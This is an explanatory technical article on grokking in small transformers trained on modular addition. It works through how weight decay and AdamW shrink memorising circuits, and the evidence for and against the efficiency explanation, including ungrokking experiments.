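# Weight decay after memorisation: how it removes memorising solutions in neural networks

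## The setting: a network that memorises first and generalises later

A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers inside it, and training changes them little by little until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Weight decay is a training rule that multiplies each weight by a number slightly below one at every step. Some small networks trained with weight decay memorise their training examples almost at once, give wrong answers to everything else for thousands of steps, and then fairly abruptly begin to answer unseen questions correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. A common explanation is that grokking happens mainly because weight decay, once the network fits its examples, shrinks whatever memorised them and leaves a part that computes the rule. Researchers disagree about whether this is what happens, and it is not obvious why shrinking every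 weight by the same proportion would remove one solution and leave another.

### Filling in an addition table

The standard test case is addition modulo a prime number P. Given two whole numbers a and b between 0 and P − 1, the network must output c, the remainder after dividing a + b by P. With P = 113, for example, 100 and 50 give 150 − 113 = 37. Experimenters train the network on a random subset of the P × P possible pairs and test it on the rest.

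Each number enters the network as a list of P entries with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes before 5. A network can get the training cells right by storing their answers one by one (a memorising solution) or by computing the sum (a generalising solution). Accuracy on the held-back cells distinguishes the two solutions, since both get the training cells right.

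Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, using tables of this kind. They trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, with about 400,000 weights. The tables covered addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials modulo 97, as well as products of permutations. In their best-known run, they trained the network on half of the division table. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely moved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. Networks trained on less data took longer to generalise. For one of the permutation tables, with 25–30% of the cells used for training, reducing that share by one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

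Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed to generalise, compared with most of the other changes to training they tried. But they left it out of their famous division run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Any account that makes weight decay the sole cause of grokking has to explain why the network generalised in that run without it.

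Most of the argument since then is based on a smaller network, which *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analysed in detail. The task was addition with P = 113, and the network trained on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs (30%). The network is a one-layer transformer. It turns each input number into a vector of 128 values (its embedding), and four attention heads combine information from a and b. A layer of 512 neurons then transforms the result, and a final matrix produces 113 scores, one for each possible answer. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples. Each step used all the examples at once ("full batch"), so one epoch is one step. The optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, was AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Training accuracy soon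 reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. The same happened from five different random starting points.

### Loss, weight norm and the decay rule

The network's score for a possible answer is a logit, and its answer is the one with the largest logit. Accuracy registers only which logit is largest. Training works on a different number, the loss, which also depends on how far ahead the right answer is. Nanda and colleagues trained on cross-entropy loss, which Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write as

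$$L = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{(x,\,y^*)} \log \frac{e^{o^{y^*}(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{o^{y'}(x)}}$$

Here D is the number of training examples, y* is the right answer to input x, and o^y(x) is the logit for answer y. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. A network with 113 equal logits has a loss of log 113, about 4.73. If the right logit exceeds each of the others by a margin m, the loss on that example is log(1 + 112e^(−m)). At m = 20 the loss is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, close to the final test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ in Nanda and colleagues' main run. The loss never reaches zero, however large the margin, so a network with perfect accuracy can always lower its loss a little by scaling up its logits.

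Unlike cross-entropy, squared loss, which is the average squared gap between the network's outputs and fixed target values, is exactly zero when the outputs equal the targets. Some of the theory of grokking assumes squared loss for this reason, so it may not apply directly to a network trained on cross-entropy.

The weight norm, written ‖θ‖, is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. A network with just two weights, 3 and 4, has norm 5. Weight decay acts on this quantity. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, take the rule from a 1988 paper by Hanson and Pratt:

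$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \alpha \nabla f_t(\theta_t)$$

The gradient ∇f points in the direction in weight space in which the loss f rises fastest. The second term therefore moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. The factor (1 − λ) shrinks every weight by the same proportion.

The other way to discourage large weights is to add a penalty, (λ′/2)‖θ‖², to the loss. The gradient of that penalty is λ′θ, so a plain gradient step subtracts an extra αλ′θ from the weights. Setting λ′ = λ/α gives the decay rule, so the two methods are equivalent for plain gradient descent.

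They come apart under Adam, a popular optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of how large that gradient has recently been. If the penalty sits inside the loss, Adam divides its pull too, and weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that, for optimisers which rescale gradients unevenly like this, no penalty strength reproduces true decay. Their remedy, AdamW, rescales only the gradient of the loss and applies the decay separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets the two updates side by side:

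$$\text{penalty in Adam:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t + \lambda\theta_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

$$\text{AdamW:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta_t$$

In these formulas, η is the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of the gradient, v̂ is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The difference matters for theoretical arguments such as that of Varma and colleagues, who reason about the minimum of loss plus penalty. Their reasoning does not automatically apply to a network trained with AdamW.

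Nanda and colleagues used PyTorch's *AdamW*, which at each step removes a fraction of every weight equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. In Loshchilov and Hutter's definition, λ is itself the fraction removed. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 1, Nanda and colleagues' training multiplies every weight by 1 − 0.001 × 1 = 0.999 at each step, before the loss gradient is applied. A weight that received no gradient would halve in about 693 steps. A decay setting of 1 is strong by ordinary standards; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.1 as typical for large language models.

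### Vectors as sums of waves

To see what the trained network computes, one has to look at its weights in terms of frequencies. Any list of p numbers is a sum of a constant and of sine and cosine waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the p positions. Take p = 5 and the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Two cosines and a constant reproduce it exactly:

| Position x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
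| Constant 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.4 cos(2πx/5), one cycle | 0.400 | 0.124 | −0.324 | −0.324 | 0.124 |
| 0.4 cos(4πx/5), two cycles | 0.400 | −0.324 | 0.124 | 0.124 | −0.324 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each wave row is a frequency component of the vector. Moving the 1 to position 1 brings in sines as well:

0.2 + 0.124 cos(2πx/5) + 0.380 sin(2πx/5) − 0.324 cos(4πx/5) + 0.235 sin(4πx/5).

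The sine and cosine of one frequency together count as that frequency's component, because a shift along the positions changes only how much of each is present.

A vector with a single nonzero entry, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), contains every available frequency in equal strength. The vector (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309) has no zeros, but it is a single cosine and so contains only one frequency. This difference underlies the claim that memorising solutions are spread over many frequencies while the generalising solution is concentrated in a few.

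With p = 113, the embedding matrix holds 128 values for each of the 113 input numbers. Each of its 128 coordinates is therefore a list of 113 values, which one can split into a constant and waves at 56 frequencies.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by turning around a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which place a and b at angles wa and wb on the circle. The attention heads and the neurons then multiply these values together and combine the products by the school identities

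$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

In effect the network has turned the point for a through the angle of b. Going past 113 costs nothing, since 113 steps of size w make a whole number of turns and lead back to the same point. That is the "modulo" part of the task. The last matrix turns the result back by the angle of each candidate answer c:

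$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, and at no other c.

A single frequency is enough in principle, but it barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. Because 113 is prime, every frequency has some wrong answer only 1/113 of a turn away from the right one, where the cosine is still 0.998. For k = 14, this happens at answers that are off by 8. For k = 35, the cosine at 8 off is −0.990, so adding the two waves nearly cancels the false peak. The main network uses five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, their cosines add up to 5 at the right answer and to about 1.4 at 8 off. At 16 off, three of the five waves are again near their peaks, but the total is still only 2.6. With all 56 frequencies, the cosines would cancel equally well at every wrong answer, as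 they do in the small table above. Five are enough because the right answer's logit only has to be clearly higher than the others.

There is unusually direct evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues also examined the ten directions in the neuron layer from which the last matrix reads the sines and cosines of those frequencies. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly across all answers. Networks from the other four random starts used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies. However, networks vary in how they represent the numbers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* credits Zhong and colleagues (2023) with identifying two representations in the embeddings,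 nicknamed "clock" and "pizza".

### Three phases, four explanations

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track its development during training. Their measures included the loss with the key frequencies deleted from the logits (excluded loss) and the loss with only those frequencies kept (restricted loss). They divided the main run into three phases. In memorisation, up to epoch 1,400, the network fits the training pairs without using the key frequencies. In circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation circuit takes shape while training and test loss both stay flat. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. In cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, training removes the memorising components and test loss drops suddenly. Memorisation ended at about the same epoch from all five random starts, but the later phase boundaries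 varied.

There are four competing views of what weight decay does in this sequence. The first, which Varma and colleagues defend, is that decay favours the circuit that produces larger logits for the same weight norm, so an efficient generalising circuit displaces an inefficient memorising one. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, and *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) take the second view, that a network that already fits its examples moves through the weight settings that preserve the fit, always in the direction that lowers the norm fastest. The third, set out in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), is that decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect, and the leftover error makes the features of the general solution grow. The fourth is that shrinking weights are not what matters. Its defenders can cite *When Data Falls Short* (2025), in which training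 a network to imitate one that had already grokked brought generalisation from 20% of the data, although none of the weight decay settings tried had done so.

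## Why weights shrink once the training examples are fitted

All four views start from the fact that weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step (0.1% in Nanda and colleagues' main run), and that only the gradient of the loss can restore what it removes.

Decay alone does not favour one solution over another, because it shrinks all weights by the same factor. In many networks it also leaves the answers unchanged. This is true of homogeneous networks of degree D, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the outputs by c^D. A three-layer network without biases (added constants) has degree 3 if its neurons are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Decay alone would shrink all of this network's logits by the same factor, so the largest would stay the largest. Decay can therefore remove a memorising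 solution and spare a generalising one only if the loss gradient opposes it less for the memorising weights.

### The balance between decay and the loss

The simplest case is plain gradient descent on a loss L plus a squared penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖². The weights stop moving where the two gradients cancel:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = -\lambda\theta$$

Multiplying each side by the weights, entry by entry, and adding up gives

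$$\lambda\|\theta\|^2 = -\langle \theta, \nabla L(\theta)\rangle$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which the loss would fall if all the weights grew in proportion. In a homogeneous network, making every weight 1% larger makes the outputs about D% larger. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives the exact identity, a version of Euler's theorem: the weights times the loss gradient equal D times the outputs times the gradient on the outputs. If s is a factor that multiplies all the outputs, currently 1, the balance becomes

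$$\lambda\|\theta\|^2 = D\left(-\frac{dL}{ds}\right)_{s=1}$$

The weight norm stays constant when the penalty strength times the squared norm equals D times the loss reduction still available from scaling up the outputs. If the penalty term is larger, the norm falls. Without a penalty, the norm of a network that fits its examples keeps growing under cross-entropy, and *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same identity to calculate how fast.

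The equation also holds for parts of a network. Suppose the logits are the sum of the outputs of two circuits, each with its own weights and each homogeneous of degree D. Repeating the derivation for one circuit's weights shows that λ times their squared norm must equal D times the loss reduction available from scaling up that circuit's output alone. *A Convex Relaxation Approach to Generalization Analysis for Parallel Positively Homogeneous Networks* (2024) proves a similar equality for each part of a network built from parallel parts. A memorising circuit can therefore keep its norm only while scaling up its output would still lower the training loss. If the other circuit already gives the training examples large margins, scaling up the memorising circuit's output would lower the loss only a little.

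Nanda and colleagues' transformer fits this description only roughly. Its neurons have biases, and its attention uses a softmax, which turns scores into proportions, so doubling all the weights does not multiply the logits by a fixed factor. The two circuits also share weight matrices. With the attention pattern fixed, the main route from input to logits runs through six matrices, which suggests a degree of about 6.

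### How fast the gradient fades

For cross-entropy, one can calculate how much resistance the loss offers. Take again an example whose right answer leads each of the 112 wrong ones by the same margin m. The gradient of its loss with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\frac{112\,e^{-m}}{1+112\,e^{-m}}$$

The size of this gradient is the probability the network still assigns to wrong answers. Multiplying it by m gives the quantity in the balance equation, which is how much scaling up the outputs would reduce the loss.

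| Margin | Loss | Size of gradient on the margin | Reduction from scaling up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.73 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 0.000005 |

Between a margin of 10 and a margin of 20, the gradient falls by a factor of about 22,000. Weight decay hardly changes over the same range, since a network of degree 6 can double its margins with weights only 12% larger. Weights therefore begin to shrink only once the examples are fitted, because the gradient that opposed decay has almost vanished. The small gradient also lets a network drift among weight settings that all preserve the fit, as described in the second view.

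Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so the gradient shrinks but does not vanish. Nanda and colleagues point out that, for this reason, it is wrong to summarise grokking as a network generalising after it reaches zero loss, as is commonly done. Weight decay shrinks the weights until the gradient has grown enough to balance it, and the weights then settle.

For a homogeneous network of degree 2, the settling point has a simple formula. Let μ be the margin that the network obtains per unit of squared norm. At the balance, the probability left on wrong answers is λ/(2μ). With μ = 0.5 and λ = 0.001, that is 0.1%, which corresponds to a margin of 11.6 and a squared norm of about 23. A penalty ten times weaker raises the margin only to 13.9. If λ is larger than about 2μ, no positive norm satisfies the equation and the weights go to zero. Two solutions with different values of μ settle at different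 losses, and the first view builds on that difference. (Under squared loss, decay likewise leaves a small residual error, which is central to the third view.)

### How long an unopposed weight lasts

With Nanda and colleagues' settings, a weight that receives no gradient would halve about every 693 steps. Over the 4,600 steps of cleanup, it would fall to 0.999^4600, or 1%, of its starting value, so cleanup is long enough for decay alone to remove the memorising weights. These figures are calculated from the settings, not measured in the run.

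Weight decay acting alone would have shrunk a weight to about one three-thousandth of its value during circuit formation, which ran from epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400. But test loss was still high at epoch 9,400, although the loss with only the key frequencies kept had been falling for some time, so memorising components were still affecting the outputs. The loss gradient must therefore have opposed decay on those weights during most of circuit formation. It opposed decay only partly, since excluded loss was rising and the sum of squared weights was falling.

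The gradient probably kept opposing decay during cleanup as well. If decay alone shrank all six matrices along a memorising route together, the route's contribution to the logits would shrink as the sixth power of their scale, halving in about 116 steps and reaching 1% in fewer than 800. The observed cleanup took roughly six times as long.

Measured rates of shrinking also suggest partial resistance to weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) fitted an exponential to the squared norm in AdamW runs where the learning rate times the decay setting was 0.001, as in Nanda and colleagues' run. The fitted rate was 0.00141 per step. An unopposed squared norm would fall at about 0.002 per step, twice as fast as the weights themselves, so the more natural reading is that the squared norm fell at about 70% of its unopposed rate. The paper instead compares the fitted rate with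 0.001 and reports an excess of 41%.

If a network generalises when its squared norm V has fallen from V₀ to some threshold V*, exponential shrinking implies a delay of

$$t = \frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_0}{V^*}$$

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) tested a version of this formula under AdamW, with an added correction factor for the rate. With the factor and the threshold fitted on a single combination of settings, the formula predicted the delays of 26 runs with other settings with an average error of 17.7%, though the delays spanned a 41-fold range. Delays varied by about 20% between runs that differed only in their random start, so the formula could hardly have been more accurate.

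In the same work, none of six networks generalised when either the norm or the weight decay was frozen during training, while all three networks trained without intervention did. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that networks held at a high norm do generalise, only much later, and attributes their apparent failure to runs that end too soon. In its experiments, the delay grew as about the 7.5th power of the norm relative to a critical value, so even a norm modestly above that value can delay generalisation past the end of an experiment. The six failures are therefore weak evidence that the norm must fall for a network to generalise, though both studies support the claim that the norm affects the timing.

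Other experiments support the dependence on ηλ only approximately. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* trained simple networks on an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates and decay settings and found that, where decay was weak, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to their product. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) raised the decay setting twentyfold, from 0.1 to 2.0, and the time to generalise fell about thirteenfold, from 1,090 epochs to 83. Most networks with a setting below about 0.016 did not generalise before training ended. At that setting, a weight subject only to decay takes about 44,000 steps to halve.

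Verma had to multiply the expected rate of shrinking by 18.6 to match one run, and the factor varied between random starts. Much of this factor may come from the units used to measure the rate. With about 4,700 training pairs in batches of 512, an epoch takes nine or ten steps, and the squared norm shrinks at twice the rate of the weights. The squared norm would therefore shrink at 18 to 20 times ηλ per epoch, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, even if the gradient had no effect.

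A delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) does not favour any one of the four views. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* cites proofs of the same scaling in linear models, which learn no features.

### What AdamW changes

The balance equation assumes plain gradient descent, and it fails badly for AdamW. With 113 possible answers, scaling up the outputs can reduce the loss by at most about 2.7 per example, for any logits. At a penalty strength of 1, the equation therefore implies that the squared norm of a degree-6 network cannot stay above about 16. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, networks trained with AdamW had reached a squared norm of about 3,900 by the time they had memorised, a gap too large to be explained by differences in degree or the number of answers. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a decay setting of 1, the squared norm fell to 0.000036 and the network never memorised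 anything, roughly as the balance equation predicts.

AdamW behaves differently because it divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. Suppose a weight receives a constant gradient of one millionth. Both quantities are then one millionth, so their ratio is about 1 and the step is the full learning rate, 0.001. A constant gradient of 1 would produce the same step. Decay removes only 0.00005 from a weight of 0.05, so a tiny gradient can move the weight twenty times as far as decay does, provided the gradient keeps the same sign.

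Under AdamW, a small gradient is not enough to explain why decay shrinks the weights. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) cites an earlier result that multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant leaves AdamW's path unchanged. A gradient that fades slowly compared with the memory of the running averages has much the same effect as one that does not fade. The size at which a weight settles depends instead on how consistently its gradient points in one direction. If the gradient has constant size but points up 52% of the time and down 48%, its average is only 0.04 of that size, and at a decay setting of 1 the weight settles near a magnitude of 0.04, compared with 1 if the gradient always points the same way.

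Xie and Li turned this into a theorem. They considered full-batch AdamW with a learning rate that never increases but whose sum over all steps is infinite. If the weights converge, they converge to a point that meets the standard first-order conditions (known as the KKT conditions) for a minimum of

$$L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|\theta_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The loss here is the original loss, without a penalty. At such a point, every weight with a nonzero gradient is exactly at the limit, either +1/λ or −1/λ. If the loss is convex, the point is a global minimum under the constraint.

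The theorem requires β₁ ≤ β₂, where β₁ and β₂ set how much weight AdamW's running averages of the gradient and its square give to past values. For the bound to hold during training, Xie and Li's analysis also requires that the two be nearly equal or that ηλ be well below 1 − β₂. They tested this on a small two-layer transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. When β₁ and β₂ met the conditions, the largest weight under AdamW fell to the predicted limits, 1 for a decay setting of 1 and 0.5 for a setting of 2, while under ordinary Adam it kept growing. With the default values of 0.9 and 0.999, which broke the conditions, AdamW's largest weight exceeded the limits.

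The difference between this bound and a squared penalty matters greatly for explaining grokking. Ten thousand weights of 0.1 have a squared norm of 100, while a single weight of 1 has a squared norm of 1, so a squared penalty is a hundred times larger for the first set. A bound of 1 on the largest weight allows both, and the small weights could all grow tenfold before the bound affected them. A memorising solution made of many small weights would then incur no penalty, and the argument that decay removes it because it has a larger squared norm would no longer hold.

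The theorem describes where AdamW ends up if it converges, but grokking happens before then. In Nanda and colleagues' run, ηλ was 0.001, which equals 1 − β₂ at the default β₂ of 0.999, so with that default even the conditions for the bound would not hold. The squared norm fell at about 70% of the free rate, which also shows that consistent full-sized steps were not maintaining most of the norm in those runs. Squared norm is still a useful record of cleanup, but one cannot assume that AdamW is minimising it. An account of cleanup under AdamW has to explain why the gradients on memorising weights stop consistently opposing the decay, or why they become too small for AdamW to rescale into full-sized steps.

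Gradients can realistically become small compared with ε, the constant in AdamW's divisor, which is commonly 10⁻⁸. A constant gradient of 10⁻⁹ then produces a step only 9% of full size, and smaller gradients shrink the step proportionally, as in plain gradient descent. Xie and Li cite work by Wang and colleagues (2021) showing that, for this reason, Adam comes to resemble non-adaptive methods as cross-entropy approaches zero. Nanda and colleagues' training loss fell below 10⁻⁶, so some of their gradients may well have been this small. Limited numerical precision has a similar effect. When they computed the loss of a one-layer network less precisely, many gradients rounded to exactly zero, and training developed sudden instabilities known as slingshots. If a weight's gradient stays at zero, then under AdamW too, weight decay shrinks it without opposition once the running average of its past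 gradients has become negligible.

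## First view: weight decay removes the solution that costs more weight

On the first view, the loss gradient on the memorising weights weakens because a second circuit, which computes the rule, also comes to fit the training examples.

Nanda and colleagues sketched this argument in an appendix that they labelled as speculation. If the general rule needs smaller weights than memorisation to reach the same training loss, a network that already fits its examples almost perfectly can still lower the sum of loss and weight penalty by relying less on memorisation and more on the rule.

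Varma and colleagues developed the sketch into a theory. They argue that grokking occurs when a network can learn both a memorising and a generalising circuit for a task, and the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. A more efficient circuit needs less weight norm to produce the same logits. If the generalising circuit were not slower to learn, the network would generalise straight away.

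Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are sufficient in a simulation that replaces the network with two fixed look-up tables, each multiplied by a trainable strength. Both tables give the right answers on the training examples, but on the test examples only the generalising table does, while the memorising table gives wrong answers with high confidence. At equal strength, the memorising table requires four times as much squared norm. The generalising table starts from a much smaller value, which slows its learning. It began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, and then largely replaced the memorising table. When they made the generalising table require more squared norm than the memorising one, test loss never fell. When both tables learned equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss. They used trained networks to examine separately whether a transformer meets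 the same conditions.

### Why the cost of memorising grows

Suppose a network fits its training examples and then receives one more. A network that has learned the rule already gives the right answer, so its weights can stay as they are. A network that memorises almost always gets the new example wrong and needs extra weight norm to fit it. The norm needed to memorise should therefore grow with the number of examples, while the norm needed for the rule should stay the same.

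With only a handful of examples, memorising presumably takes less weight than learning the rule. Varma and colleagues call the number of examples at which the two take equal weight the critical dataset size. Decay should favour the rule well above this size and memorisation well below it. They also predicted that the critical size does not depend on the strength of decay, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. This requires the weight each circuit needs to grow with the logit at the same rate. Otherwise, changing the decay changes the size of the logits and therefore the ratio between the weights the two circuits need.

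The argument gives a reason for memorising to become expensive, but none for the rule to be cheap. (That the rule uses only a few frequencies does not settle this, since a squared penalty does not directly reward concentration.)

To measure how much weight each circuit needs, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers that contained, as far as possible, only one of the circuits. They produced memorising networks by giving the training pairs random labels, which left no rule to learn, and generalising networks by training on large shares of the addition table. They varied the random initialisation, the strength of weight decay and the number of training examples. Among networks with similar logits on the right answers, the weight norm of the memorising networks rose with the number of examples, while that of the generalising networks showed no trend.

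This is good evidence for the basic claim, but the weight needed varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks needed less than some generalising ones. Random labels may also exaggerate the weight needed to memorise real sums, because a + b equals b + a and a network can store one answer for both orders. The exaggeration is probably small, because with 30% of the table in the training set, mirrored pairs would save only about 15% of the entries.

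### How decay can erase a circuit

A network multiplies weights together, which may explain why the memorising circuit disappears instead of becoming somewhat smaller. The circuit's larger weight penalty does not explain this by itself.

Suppose a circuit produces a logit z by multiplying D weights. Many combinations give the same z, at different costs. With three weights and z = 8, the combination 8, 1, 1 has a sum of squares of 66, and 2, 2, 2 has a sum of 12. Equal weights are always cheapest. Each is then z^(1/D), and the cost is

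$$\text{cost}(z) = D\,z^{2/D}$$

Doubling the logit therefore multiplies the weight decay penalty by 4 if D = 1, by 2 if D = 2, and by 1.59 if D = 3.

Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, proved that this rule describes where training can settle. Replacing each weight in a network with a product of D factors, and putting a squared penalty on the factors, gives the same minima as a penalty proportional to the 2/D power of the original weight's size. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, use the corresponding rule for networks that only multiply matrices. The rule for D = 2 also applies to ordinary neurons. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) explains that weight decay on a ReLU neuron amounts to a penalty on the product of the norms of its input and output weights. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized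 Neural Layers* (2021) found that weight decay matched the predicted penalty throughout training in an image classifier whose layers were products of two matrices.

Now take a toy case. Two circuits together must supply a logit of 1, and the memorising circuit costs four times as much as the generalising circuit for the same logit. If the generalising circuit supplies a share g, the total cost, leaving out a constant factor, is

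$$C(g) = g^{2/D} + 4\,(1-g)^{2/D}$$

| Generalising share g | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1/65 | 3.88 | 3.95 | 4.02 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 3.15 |
| 4/5 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With D = 1, the weight penalty is lowest at g = 4/5, so the memorising circuit keeps 20% of the logit. The penalty grows with the square of each circuit's logit, so a small contribution from the memorising circuit adds less than it removes from the generalising circuit's penalty. With D = 2, each unit of logit adds a fixed amount to the penalty, and that amount is larger for the memorising circuit. The penalty therefore keeps falling as logit moves to the generalising circuit, until the memorising circuit contributes nothing.

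With D = 3, the penalty per unit of output falls as a circuit grows. Setting the slope of C to zero gives (1 − g)/g = 4³ = 64, or g = 1/65. Below that share, the penalty pushes the generalising circuit back towards zero, even though at full size its penalty would be a quarter of the memorising circuit's. Above that share, the penalty pushes the memorising circuit to zero. With D factors, the exponent 3 becomes D/(D − 2). For D = 6, roughly the degree of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the threshold is 1/9.

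Varma and colleagues proved a more general version. With two or more factors, the arrangement with the lowest total of loss and penalty gives the whole logit to the most efficient circuit. With fewer than two, every circuit keeps some of it. Their simulation used 1.2 factors, at which the memorising table would keep a ninth. But training can get stuck before it reaches the lowest total. In matrix networks with more than two layers, for example, gradient descent can settle on a needlessly complicated solution. Wang and Jacot proved that the noise from training these networks on randomly drawn examples eventually moves them to a simpler solution and never back, though this can take extremely long. Nanda and colleagues trained on all examples at every step, so their networks had no such noise.

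The toy case also suggests a possible source of the delay. Assume plain gradient descent, a total logit held at 1, and decay that removes 0.1% of each weight per step. With D = 2, a generalising circuit that starts with a thousandth of the logit reaches half after about 1,500 steps, and one that starts with a millionth takes about 2,600. With D = 3, a circuit that starts with 2% takes about 2,400 steps, one that starts with 1.6% takes about 4,300, and one that starts with 1.5% never reaches half. AdamW would give different numbers. In general, the generalising circuit grows slowly for a long time and then accelerates. With three or more factors, decay cannot start this growth, so the loss gradient has to lift the generalising circuit past the threshold while the examples are still badly fitted.

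This picture fits Varma and colleagues' observation that a trained network's key frequencies are typically those that were already strongest at random initialisation. Nanda and colleagues give a looser version of the same idea, in which each part of an unfinished circuit has only a weak effect on the loss until the other parts improve, so all the gradients grow together.

### Retraining on too few examples

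If the critical dataset size exists, a network that has generalised should go back to memorising when it is trained further on fewer examples than that. Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal and named it ungrokking. To test it, they trained transformers on the complete table for P = 113 and then continued training on a subset. In one set of runs they used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs (3% to 12% of the table), with ten random starts for each. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

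Final test accuracy dropped sharply from high to near zero as the subset got smaller, and the curves for different decay settings were almost the same, as predicted. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, with 100,000 further steps of training, and found ungrokking in many of them. For most of these tasks, the transition also did not depend on the decay setting.

This is the best evidence for the first view. The network already answered every pair in the subset correctly, so the data did not require a different solution. There was also no new task to learn, which is often what makes networks forget old ones. Weight decay's bias towards solutions with smaller weights explains the result well. However, the result does not show that the network contains two separate circuits, because it would also follow from any other account in which decay moves a network towards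 the smallest weights that fit the examples.

Ungrokking is also hard to explain using the toy case with three or more factors. In that case, a memorising circuit that has shrunk almost to nothing should stay small even after it needs less weight than the generalising circuit. In practice it grows, perhaps because AdamW can turn very small gradients into full-sized steps.

### Training near the critical size

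Varma and colleagues also considered the case where the two circuits are about equally efficient. Either one takes over, or the network ends up with a mixture of both and generalises only partly, which they call semi-grokking. Their theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it.

Semi-grokking is hard to produce because the time to generalise rises steeply as the dataset shrinks, and because networks with different random starts form circuits that differ in efficiency. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training. In one example, test accuracy rose late and settled at 83%.

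A network trained on 1,532 examples reached 55% accuracy at about epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs, and then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient generalising circuit, and they guess that many of the other semi-grokking runs would also have generalised fully with more time. If so, middling accuracy in those runs was a slow stage of training rather than a final balance. Test loss in the 1,532-example run later rose again, which they could not explain.

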